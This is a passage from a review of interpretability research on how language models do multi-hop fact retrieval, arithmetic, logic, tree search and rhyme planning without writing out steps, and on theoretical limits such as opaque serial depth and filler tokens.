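In one branch of the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". In the other, features for "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital city. The branches meet at features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut, so the model did not rely entirely on the two steps.

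Lindsey and colleagues checked this graph by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, but the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital and left the "Texas" features almost unchanged. The researchers also ran the question with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the "California" features. When they substituted these for the "Texas" features in the Dallas question, the model answered "Sacramento". When the new place was not a US state, they had to activate its features more strongly to change the answer.

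This is strong evidence about one question, which the researchers chose because their method worked well on it. In 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeated the test on more questions, using the J-lens to swap one concept for another. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-hop prompts, the researchers swapped each bridge entity for a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as a success only if the matching new answer became the model's first choice. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

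When the researchers tried swaps at different depths, swapping the bridge entities took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves. The model therefore appears to use "spider" before it has retrieved "eight". This result is evidence against another explanation, that the lens direction for "spider" might contain a little of "eight" and the direction for "ant" a little of "six", so that swapping them inserts the new answer directly. If the bridge swap worked only in that way, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

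If later layers look up facts about whatever concept the swap inserts, the same swap should work for different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" produced China's capital, language and continent in response to three different prompts. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were concentrated in trials where the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens, so a failed swap may mean that the lens direction matches the model's own representation poorly, rather than that the model skipped the step.

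The researchers also tested whether the directions the J-lens finds have a special role in this reasoning. For each bridge entity, they built a probe without using the lens. They averaged the activations from prompts that hinted at the entity with different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the entities. They split each probe into a part that 25 lens directions could express, which accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder.

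| What the researchers swapped, over 90 prompts | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The part that lens directions could express | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its original values | 6% |

The small part of the probe had the larger effect. The remainder seems to work mainly by causing later layers to recreate the new bridge entity in the lens part. When the researchers blocked this route, the remainder lost almost all of its effect (last row).

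### Shortcuts and direct recall

Even when a model can take both steps, it doesn't always need to. Suppose someone asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model could recall that she was born in 1984, and then that the United States hosted that year's Games in Los Angeles. But it could also answer "the United States" because Johansson is American, without finding the year.

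Researchers can detect some shortcuts by leaving out part of the question. Biran and colleagues discarded a question if the model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is". This test doesn't catch a model that has memorised the answer to the whole question. A survey by Pan and colleagues reports that models' accuracy falls by nearly a factor of three when researchers exclude shortcuts more thoroughly. It also reports that models build a hidden representation of the bridge entity when they take both steps, but not on questions where a shortcut is available.

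Shortcuts also cause trouble when developers try to update what a model knows. Suppose they edit a model to give Houston as the capital of Texas. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model that first identifies Texas and then looks up its capital will answer Houston, but one that links Dallas directly to Austin will still answer Austin. Pan and colleagues describe evidence that some of these failures come from neurons that directly link the first and last items of a chain.

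Models may use both routes at once. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions that combine two, three or four facts. If a model takes the steps in order, the first bridge entity should become readable at a lower layer than the final answer. The table gives the averages for questions that Llama 3 answered correctly.

| Facts in the question | First bridge entity readable | Final answer readable |
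|---|---|---|
| 2 | Layer 4.6 | Layer 10.1 |
| 3 | Layer 4.1 | Layer 4.6 |
| 4 | Layer 5.6 | Layer 4.2 |

With four facts, the answer appeared first. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and propose that models recall a broad set of associations and then select the relevant ones. In the spider sentence, the feed-forward blocks of the shallow layers might recall several concepts the words suggest, including "spider", "silk" and "eight". Attention in the deeper layers would then select those that fit the question. The model could get "eight" partly from "spider" and partly directly from "legs" and "webs", and stepwise reasoning would be only the most likely of several routes.

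To find out whether early recall affects the answer, the researchers disrupted activations at different positions and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, an older and weaker model, disrupting shallow layers at the last few words lowered it more than disrupting them at the subject of the question. In Llama 3, the subject mattered much more. They conclude that weaker models depend more on direct recall, especially in longer chains.

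The reversal in the table is a problem for a strict step-by-step account of long chains. It is much less of a problem for two-hop questions, where Liu and colleagues found no reversal. The reversal also didn't appear in GPT-J's averages, where even the answer to a four-fact question became readable only around layer 9.5, after the first bridge entity. An answer that Patchscopes can read in a shallow layer may be only one of many candidates, and the model may not have used it yet. The Dallas graph contains both the steps and a shortcut, which fits a mixture of routes.

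Direct recall is a less likely explanation for a correct answer when nobody has reason to mention the two facts together. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The questions were varied enough that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

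| Model, answering immediately | Two-hop questions correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% |

Greenblatt helped Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro reach their scores by adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which gave the models extra positions to compute at but no new information. Without the numbers, Opus 4 scored 17% and Gemini 3 Pro 46%. There is also a small chance that Gemini's score is too high, because its written reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt used a workaround and marked an answer wrong if it came back with reasoning, but some reasoning may have stayed hidden.

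The improvement since GPT-4 is still large. In 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to have trouble combining facts without writing anything down, and suggested asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 168 in all 128 attempts. This question is easier than a two-hop one in one respect, because a model can look up both numbers at the same time.

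### When a model knows both facts but doesn't join them

A model can know two facts and still fail to combine them because the first hop happens late or because the bridge entity is too prominent. Pan and colleagues describe cases in which upper layers emphasised the bridge entity so much that it outweighed the correct answer, as if a model answered "spider" when asked for the number of legs.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found a more complete failure when they taught models invented facts. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. No earlier text could have taught a model that Russ's spouse was born in Showing, so it can't answer correctly by remembering the combined fact.

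They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about 693 such chains, with 30 wordings of each question. For 450 of the chains, the training also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models the skill. For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts. The models could recall those facts, and they usually answered the new two-hop questions correctly if they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

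The result depended heavily on how the models had learned the facts:

- Llama 3 8B could answer some of the questions immediately if both facts had appeared in the same training document, or if both were in the prompt.
- It also had some success when only the first fact was invented. In this test the researchers taught it, for example, a fictional person's favourite programming language, and then asked who created that language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly.

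The 20% score is low, but the model knew only about 65% of the second facts, so even combining facts perfectly would have scored only about 65%. Success on this test is also better evidence of two-step reasoning than success on two facts from the same document, because training on a shared document can link the first item directly to the last.

Storing the facts in the wrong order across layers doesn't seem to explain the complete failure. If the layers that hold Hay's birthplace sit below the layers that hold Russ's marriage, the model retrieves Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But if training scattered the facts at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have answered roughly half the questions. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, and the model still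 couldn't combine them. Rewarding the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10 didn't help either, because it learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

They suggest instead that the bridge entity is in the wrong form for the second lookup. When the model learns who Russ married, it learns to produce a representation of Hay that leads to the word "Hay" as output. When it learns where Hay comes from, it starts from a representation of the word "Hay" as input. Training doesn't force these two representations to match, so the result of the first lookup may not work as the start of the second.

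*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of mismatch in a small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on facts made of abstract symbols. The network learned all the individual facts, but only some of them appeared in two-hop questions during training. The researchers then tested it on new combinations.

| | Second fact had appeared in two-hop training questions | Second fact had not |
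|---|---|---|
| First fact had appeared in them | Succeeded | Failed |
| First fact had not | Succeeded, after longer training | Failed |

Success depended only on the second fact. Zhang and colleagues explain this by what the upper layers learn from a single fact. When the network is asked where Hay comes from, the lower layers find "Showing" by about layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. When it is asked where Russ's spouse comes from, the lower layers find "Hay", and the upper layers have to look up "Showing". They can't do this if they have only learned to output the answer that the lower layers found.

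Two kinds of evidence support the explanation. For single facts, a linear formula could predict the final activation almost perfectly from the activation at layer 5, which is what we would expect if the upper layers do little more than convert the answer into an output. The formula worked much less well for two-hop questions. The second kind of evidence is that the first hop seemed to work properly. After enough training, the researchers could take the representation of a bridge entity from one fact, insert it into a question that reached the same entity through another fact, and still get the right answer.

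This could also explain why Llama 3 8B did better when the second fact was a real one. Ordinary text may have given the model practice in using facts about programming languages as the second step of a chain, but it could not have done so for the invented facts about Hay. Balesni and colleagues do not explain the difference, and nobody has tested this explanation on their data. A network with eight layers and a vocabulary of symbols may also differ too much from a large language model for the explanation to apply.

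If the upper layers lack the second fact, researchers can either train those layers on it or send the bridge entity back to the layers that already store it. Zhang and colleagues tried both. Training the upper layers on the missing facts, in the form of internal activations, greatly improved the results on the combinations that had failed. For the second approach, they built a looped network whose top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, and fed its final activations through it a second time. This network succeeded on all four kinds of combination. A standard model gets a similar second pass when it writes "Hay" as a token, because the word then enters the lowest layer in the same form as in the fact about Hay's birthplace.

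## How do models calculate, deduce and plan ahead?

A model mainly has to retrieve facts to answer a two-hop question. Retrieval alone is not enough for arithmetic, logic puzzles or unfinished couplets, because there are far too many of them to store. A model could solve them with one general procedure, such as adding column by column and carrying, or with many narrow rules that each help with some problems, such as "two even numbers have an even sum". Researchers have found evidence of both, sometimes in the same model.

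### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward blocks in the middle and later layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to answer most arithmetic prompts correctly.

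Each of these neurons activates for certain arithmetic problems, and many of them then raise the scores of certain answers. One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and promotes the numbers in that range, which requires only a rough estimate of the difference. Suppose two more neurons are active for 226 − 68, one promoting 140 to 160 and the other promoting numbers that end in 8. Then 158 is the only number that all three promote. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", in which no single rule gives the answer but the correct number gets the most support.

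The researchers sorted the neurons by comparing the sums that activated each one with the sums that each rule covers. They counted an overlap of 60% as a match, and 91% of the important neurons matched at least one type of rule. They had chosen the types by looking at the neurons, so this figure partly reflects their own choices.

Ablation gives better evidence. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the sums covered by that type's rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. Accuracy didn't collapse, presumably because several other rules also apply to each sum.

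In a sample of 100 sums, more neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave slightly less support to the correct answer. This was surprising because, if the model failed for lack of rules for some sums, fewer neurons should apply to the ones it got wrong.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion from two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, together with Llama 3.1 8B. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that the models represent a number *a* approximately as

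h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The matrix C maps the nine entries in brackets into the residual stream. With a single period T, the numbers would form a helix, moving along a line while going around a circle, but the models use four circles at once.

To add two numbers, a model can add their angles on each circle, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. For 36 + 59, this gives:

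| Numbers per turn | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The straight-line part rules out 195. The other circles help because neighbouring numbers on the last one are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94. On the circle of ten they are 36° apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because adding along a line alone would be less accurate.

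To test the helix representation, researchers replaced GPT-J's activation at the first number with one rebuilt from the helix formula. This raised the score of the correct answer by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the original activation and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed what goes into the step that adds the angles and what comes out, but they could not isolate the step itself. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities to do it.

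The two accounts are more compatible than they look. Many important neurons in GPT-J respond periodically to *a*, *b* or *a* + *b*. A neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 responds to the sum's position on the circle of ten, and can also be described as a narrow rule about last digits. The model would then store numbers as a helix, and its neurons would apply the rules to them. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for the sum explained less of the model's behaviour.

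### Rough size and last digit

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their attribution graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths:

1. One path estimates the size. Its features stand for rough sums, such as "about 36 plus about 57", and lead to an answer of about 92.
2. The other path works out the last digit. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promotes answers that end in 5.
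3. The paths then meet. The numbers ending in 5 around there are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest to 92.

The answer is still correct if the estimate is off by less than 5, but an estimate of 89 would have given 85. The method involves no carrying, although the model describes carrying the one when asked how it did the sum.

In 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* showed how a single feature can join the two paths. The researchers used the J-lens to read the input and output weights of a feature that is active when a sum ends in 95. The input weights respond both to numbers that end in 5 and to numbers whose last two digits are near 95. The output weights promote 95 and suppress competing outputs.

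The last-digit path is a lookup table with only 100 possible pairs of digits. Each entry works for any two numbers with those endings, so the table is far more general than a list of memorised sums. Children who learn column addition also memorise such a table. The model's method is unusual because it replaces carrying with an estimate.

### From 21 to 42 to 49

These methods explain a single operation, but the same 2026 study also traced a calculation with three, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, through Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers read the J-lens at the final position, numbering the layers so that the last is 100. None of the intermediate results appeared in roughly the first third of the network. The number 21 first ranked top at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers.

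The numbers appear in the order we would expect if the model adds, doubles and adds again, but the model might not use them. To test this, the researchers changed one number at a time. To change 21 to 30, for example, they averaged the activations from many prompts in which the first result was 30, subtracted the average for prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference to the residual stream at a single layer. If the model was about to use the 21, this change should move its answer towards 30 × 2 + 7 = 67.

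Replacing 21 changed the answer at around layer 71 but had no effect at much earlier or later layers. Replacing 42 changed it at around layer 79, and replacing 49 changed it only near the end. The model therefore uses each result at about the depth where the lens shows it, and no longer uses 21 once it has computed 42.

The researchers also drew an attribution graph for this sum in Claude Sonnet 4.5, with J-lens directions as its nodes. It contained a node for "doubled", which suggests that the model had merged "×" and "2" into one operation. They then swapped concepts to test the graph:

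| Swap | Answer if the model uses the new concept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "doubled" to "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| 42 to 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| 21 to 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 became the top answer |
| 7 to another number | 42 plus that number | More probable, but 49 stayed first |
| 4 or 17 to another number | Depends on the number | Almost no effect |

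In the second and third rows, the researchers inserted the same number, 63, but the model gave different answers because different operations remained to be done. The model therefore can't have been treating 63 simply as a candidate answer.

The last row shows a gap in the graph. The model obviously uses 4 and 17, so it must add them in a form that the J-lens doesn't capture, perhaps with rules like those found in smaller models. Most of the influence on the answer also passes through parts of the activations that the graph doesn't label. The evidence fits a general multi-step procedure in which narrow rules may carry out some of the steps.

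A model can do this kind of calculation while writing something unrelated. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to calculate 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "nine" and then, at higher layers, "seven".

### When the order of the steps changes

The expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 lists its operations in the order they must be done. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a problem doesn't list them in that order.

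Researchers trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions, such as "a = 1 + 4, d = 5 − a, c = 1 + d", and asked it for the last value. All results were remainders after division by 23, which kept the numbers small. When every chain listed its steps in the order of calculation, the model learned to solve new chains of up to five steps perfectly. It solved 99% of six-step chains and nearly 90% of seven-step chains, although its training data included none that long.

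Patching showed that the model computed the result of each step at the end of that step and passed it on to the next. In one test, the researchers changed the numbers in the first two steps but kept the result of the second step the same. For example, they replaced "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5" with "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10", which also makes *d* equal to 15. Inserting activations from the altered chain had an effect during the first two steps but little after that, evidently because the later steps depended on *d* and not on the numbers used to compute it.

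Each step was six tokens long. When the researchers limited attention to the latest six tokens, a step could not draw on the previous one, and the model lost its ability completely. It recovered quickly when they widened the window to include the previous result.

Training on chains with their steps in varying order produced a worse method. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the model tended to string the numbers together with the signs written in front of them. Take the steps m = 16 − 5 and b = z + 22, with two versions of the step between them:

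| Middle step | Correct calculation | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| z = m − 11 | 11 − 11 + 22 = 22 | 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22 |
| z = 11 − m | 11 − 11 + 22 = 22 | 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44 |

In the second version, subtracting *m* means subtracting 16 and adding 5, so the signs inside *m* have to flip, but the shortcut leaves them unchanged. The shortcut is easy to learn because it works whenever no variable is subtracted, but it is unreliable.

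In this study, models learned to calculate step by step when trained on a fixed layout, but learned a shortcut when trained on varied layouts. Pan and colleagues summarise the result almost the other way round, as a shortcut that works on fixed layouts and breaks on shuffled ones. Varied layouts probably led to the shortcut because the model can attend only to earlier text. If "z = 11 − m" comes before "m = 16 − 5", the model can't compute *z* when it reads the first equation, and has to keep the unfinished step until *m* is available.

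Lin and colleagues found the same weakness with subtracted variables in leading language models of the time when the models had to answer without writing out their steps. Those models had learned from text that presents premises in many different orders. Newer models may do better.

### Searching a tree backwards

Finding a route through a tree also takes several dependent steps. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, by Brinkmann and colleagues, studies a small network that has to get from the top of a tree to a goal. Pan and colleagues explain that the network uses an algorithm called backward chaining, which starts from the goal and works back to the top.

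Suppose the prompt lists the links of this tree in random order, and the network has to get from A to H:

| Node | Leads to |
|---|---|
| A | B, C |
| B | D, E |
| C | F, G |
| E | H, I |

Searching forwards from A, the network would have to choose between B and C without information about which one leads to H. Searching backwards from H involves no choices, because each node has only one parent. An attention head in one layer locates the link that ends in H, which starts at E. A head in the next layer locates the link from B to E, and a third head locates the link from A to B. The path is therefore A, B, E, H, and the first move is to B.

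This search climbs one level per layer, so in a deep tree it could run out of layers before reaching the top. The network compensates in two ways. It uses some token positions as working memory, where it can climb other parts of the tree in parallel. For example, while one position gets from H to E, another could get from E to A, and joining the two would give the whole path. The network also looks one step ahead from its current node. At B, this could show that D is a dead end.

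### Logic in full-size models

For language models of ordinary size, researchers have a much less detailed picture of deduction. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters or slightly fewer on problems such as

A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is

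where ¬ means "not". Since B is false, ¬B is true, and so C is true. The problems covered eleven rules of logic. Some also required the model to work out an intermediate value first.

The researchers replaced the activations of each part of the prompt with an average, one layer at a time, to see which layers needed that part. The facts mattered most in early layers, the formula in middle layers and the final question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the formula came before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the layout of the prompt.

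Patching then showed that information collected at the last token of each part, such as the word "False" in "B is False". In the middle layers, attention heads copied the truth values from the facts to the places where the formula uses A and B. On harder problems, the facts still mattered in late layers.

A study by Hong and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues summarise, found four kinds of attention head in Mistral and Gemma models: those that locate the relevant rule, move information, process it and choose the answer. That earlier study covered only simple problems with "if... then" rules.

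These findings explain less than those on the tree-searching network. They show when a model handles the facts and the formula, and where it keeps them, but not how it works out that "¬A or ¬B" is true. It could apply "not" and then "or", or it could have a separate rule for each common pattern. The analysis also covers only pairs of problems that a model answered correctly both before and after the researchers flipped a fact. When the facts came first, Qwen3-8B got both answers right in 75% of pairs, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 38% and Mistral 7B in 35%. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, so many of the two weaker models' successes may be luck.

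### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. The researchers had expected the model, which writes one token at a time, to compose the line without a plan and look for a rhyme only at the last word.

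When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which also rhymes. When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green", even though this doesn't rhyme. The early features therefore helped determine how the line ended.

A plan to rhyme should also affect the words before the rhyme. The 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested this with the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the next line, the J-lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the word before the rhyme changed to suit it, and the ending became "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

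This is good evidence that the model uses a word it has not yet written to choose the words that lead up to it. But the researchers applied the swap at every position, including the one just before "coming", so the result doesn't show that the model selected the rhyme at the start of the line and kept it. The model might have recomputed the rhyme at each word. Planned rhymes also appeared in J-lens readouts at the line break in a larger set of couplets, so early selection is at least not unique to this example.

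There is little evidence about planning over longer spans. In these couplets the plan covers six or seven words. In a small experiment that went further, researchers used seven prompts to ask a model to think of something, such as an animal, without naming it yet. The item the model later named was typically already at or near the top of the J-lens while the model was still reading the instruction. This shows only that the model can choose a word early, not that it can plan a sequence of steps.

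The researchers also found that removing the strongest J-lens directions made the model much worse at writing sonnets, but a model could write a sonnet by planning each line separately. Yan and colleagues found that the J-lens mostly detects concepts the model will express soon, so it could miss a plan for a distant paragraph. None of these experiments shows whether a model plans the structure of an essay or a proof before it begins.

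### Which mechanisms work on new problems?

A mechanism can be general in one respect and narrow in another, as with the helix in GPT-J. The researchers fitted a helix with the same four periods separately for several other tasks. When the model subtracted 23, the helix worked almost as well as the original activation, recovering 7.05 of a possible 7.45. When it multiplied by 1.5, the helix recovered only 5.16 of 7.86, so the model may also represent numbers in other ways. In the study of narrow rules, about 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were unique to that operation.

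Both studies also used numbers that the models process as single tokens. Models that process each digit as a separate token need some way to combine the digits, and may use an algorithm more like column addition.

| Mechanism | Evidence that it generalises | Known or likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and circles for short sums | The same parts handle thousands of sums | Frequent errors in weaker models; untested on long numbers |
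| Steps in a fixed order | Works on longer chains than in training | Models didn't learn it from varied orders |
| Stringing numbers together | Works if no variable is subtracted | Fails when one is |
| Backward search of a tree | Doesn't depend on which nodes the tree contains | Number of layers |
| Stages in logic problems | Same order for eleven rules and two layouts | Studied only where models succeeded |
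| Planned rhymes | The model adapts the line to an inserted word | Shown mainly for single lines |

The order of information matters in logic as well as arithmetic. Qwen3-8B answered 87% of the logic problems correctly when the facts came first, but only 74% when the formula came first. Chen and colleagues found the same sequence of stages in both cases, but when the formula comes first, the model has to evaluate it at later tokens, because attention at the formula's own tokens can't reach the facts that follow. Mistral 7B was an exception, scoring 65% with the facts first and 67% with the formula first, though neither score was much better than guessing.

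## How many steps can a model take without writing them down?

The small network that searches a tree backwards can run out of layers before it reaches the top of the tree. Every transformer has this kind of limit, because a step that uses an earlier step's result must happen in a higher layer.

It is less obvious how many steps fit into those layers, because some chains that look strictly serial can be shortened. Take the street game in which a ball is under one of five cups and the dealer swaps the cups two at a time. The ball starts at position 1, and the dealer swaps positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, then 3 and 5. Following the ball takes four steps, each of which needs the one before:

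1 → 2 → 3 → 1 → 1

But a solver can also merge swaps without knowing where the ball is. The first two swaps together send position 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2. The last two send 1 to 5, 3 to 1 and 5 to 3. These two mergers don't depend on each other, so the solver can do both at once. Combining the results shows that the ball goes from 1 to 3 and back to 1, and this takes two rounds instead of four. Each further round doubles the number of swaps the solver can handle, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps.

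If each step or round takes one layer, a 40-layer model that follows the ball can handle 40 swaps. One that merges swaps can handle far more if it has room to do each round's merges in parallel. Both run out of layers if the game is long enough.

### What the proofs establish

The main theoretical results come from the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal. Pan and colleagues summarise them as showing that a transformer of constant depth can't solve problems whose serial computation grows with the input, such as finding out whether two points in a network are connected. The argument goes roughly like this:

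1. Assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer, and that the precision of the numbers inside grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.
2. A constant-depth threshold circuit of reasonable size can then reproduce anything the transformer does in one pass.
3. Such circuits can't solve certain serial problems of every length. This is a conjecture that most complexity theorists accept.
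4. So the transformer can't solve those problems at every length either.

The five-cup game is one of those problems. (With four cups or fewer, a faster parallel method needs only a fixed number of rounds.) The theorem applies as inputs grow without limit, so it doesn't give the number of swaps at which a particular model has to fail. It also concerns the best possible parameters, and a trained model may fail much sooner. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which models needed a minimum number of layers to complete certain multi-hop tasks.

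A model can get past this limit by writing down intermediate results. Suppose a network can handle four swaps per pass and the game has twelve. After the first four swaps, it writes "1", the ball's position. That token enters the bottom layer on the next pass, which needs only the "1" and the next four swaps. The game takes three passes. In general, *n* swaps at *k* per pass take *n*/*k* passes, rounded up.

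Merrill and Sabharwal also worked out how the number of tokens a model writes affects what it can solve, assuming a slightly modified form of the rescaling inside the network. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can play the cup game however long the game runs. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Again, this shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

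### Counting the operations

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a measure of the computation a model can do between one piece of readable text and the next. They call it opaque serial depth, and it is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that doesn't pass through a readable token. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from an AI safety organisation, gives a rough formula for a standard transformer:

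depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the number of dimensions in the residual stream, and n is the number of tokens in the text. The brackets mean rounding up. As in the cup game, the logarithms come from combining things in pairs. Adding eight numbers this way takes three rounds instead of seven.

GPT-3 has 96 layers and 12,288 dimensions, and it can process 2,048 tokens. Its depth is therefore about 96 × (56 + 11 + 17) = 8,064. Doubling the text length would add only 96 to this depth, while doubling the number of layers would double it.

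Among open models that reason in text, Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000, and the figure has changed little in recent years. Developers have mostly given models more serial computation by having them write more. Each operation counted in the depth is something like adding two numbers, so a depth of 8,064 allows far fewer than 8,064 steps of reasoning. Looking up a single fact may take several layers, each with dozens of these operations in sequence.

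### Adding dots

If the prompt contains a hundred dots between the question and the answer, the model processes each dot through all its layers, which gives it a hundred extra positions at which to compute. But any chain of operations from the question to the answer still has to fit into the same number of layers. A dot enters the bottom layer as the same embedding whatever the model has computed so far, so it can't carry a result back down as the written "1" did.

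Dots can therefore help with work that a model can do in parallel, such as recalling two unrelated numbers. They may also help with a chain that is too long, but only if the model can rearrange it, for example by merging pairs of swaps at different dots.

Early experiments with such filler tokens were discouraging, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). In 2023 Lanham and colleagues replaced models' written reasoning with dots and found no benefit. Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that small transformers could learn to use dots, but only after training on written solutions whose steps could run in parallel. One task was to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, where each set of three can be checked separately. Goyal and colleagues trained models with a special pause token, which improved results when it was used from pretraining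 onwards but gave mixed results when it was introduced only in fine-tuning.

Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler without special training. Brauer and colleagues tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, by requiring them to answer immediately, with or without filler.

| Example question | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
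| Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| 3*y* − 79, where *x* = 51 and *y* = 2*x* − 21 | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, but scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as we would expect, since the model can't attend to text that comes later. Very long filler eventually made the models worse. Qwen 3 480B, another large model, improved only from 43% to 47% on the letter questions and not at all on addition.

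The largest gains were on the equations, which is surprising because each step needs the result of the one before. In the example, the model has to get from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and then 164. But DeepSeek V3 already solved 31% of these problems without filler, so the whole chain can fit into its layers. Extra positions could make each operation more reliable without letting the model do more steps in sequence.

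Brauer and colleagues found support for this reading in the model's activations, using the logit lens to compare 500 problems under three conditions. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, each in a later layer than the last. With 25 filler dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. On these problems, computing over dots looks like an ordinary single pass with more token positions, and quite unlike written reasoning.

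### What the dots contain

When a problem required adding two numerical facts, the logit lens showed the first number most clearly at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The total appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong, both numbers were still readable but the total was missing, so the model had usually found the facts but failed to add them.

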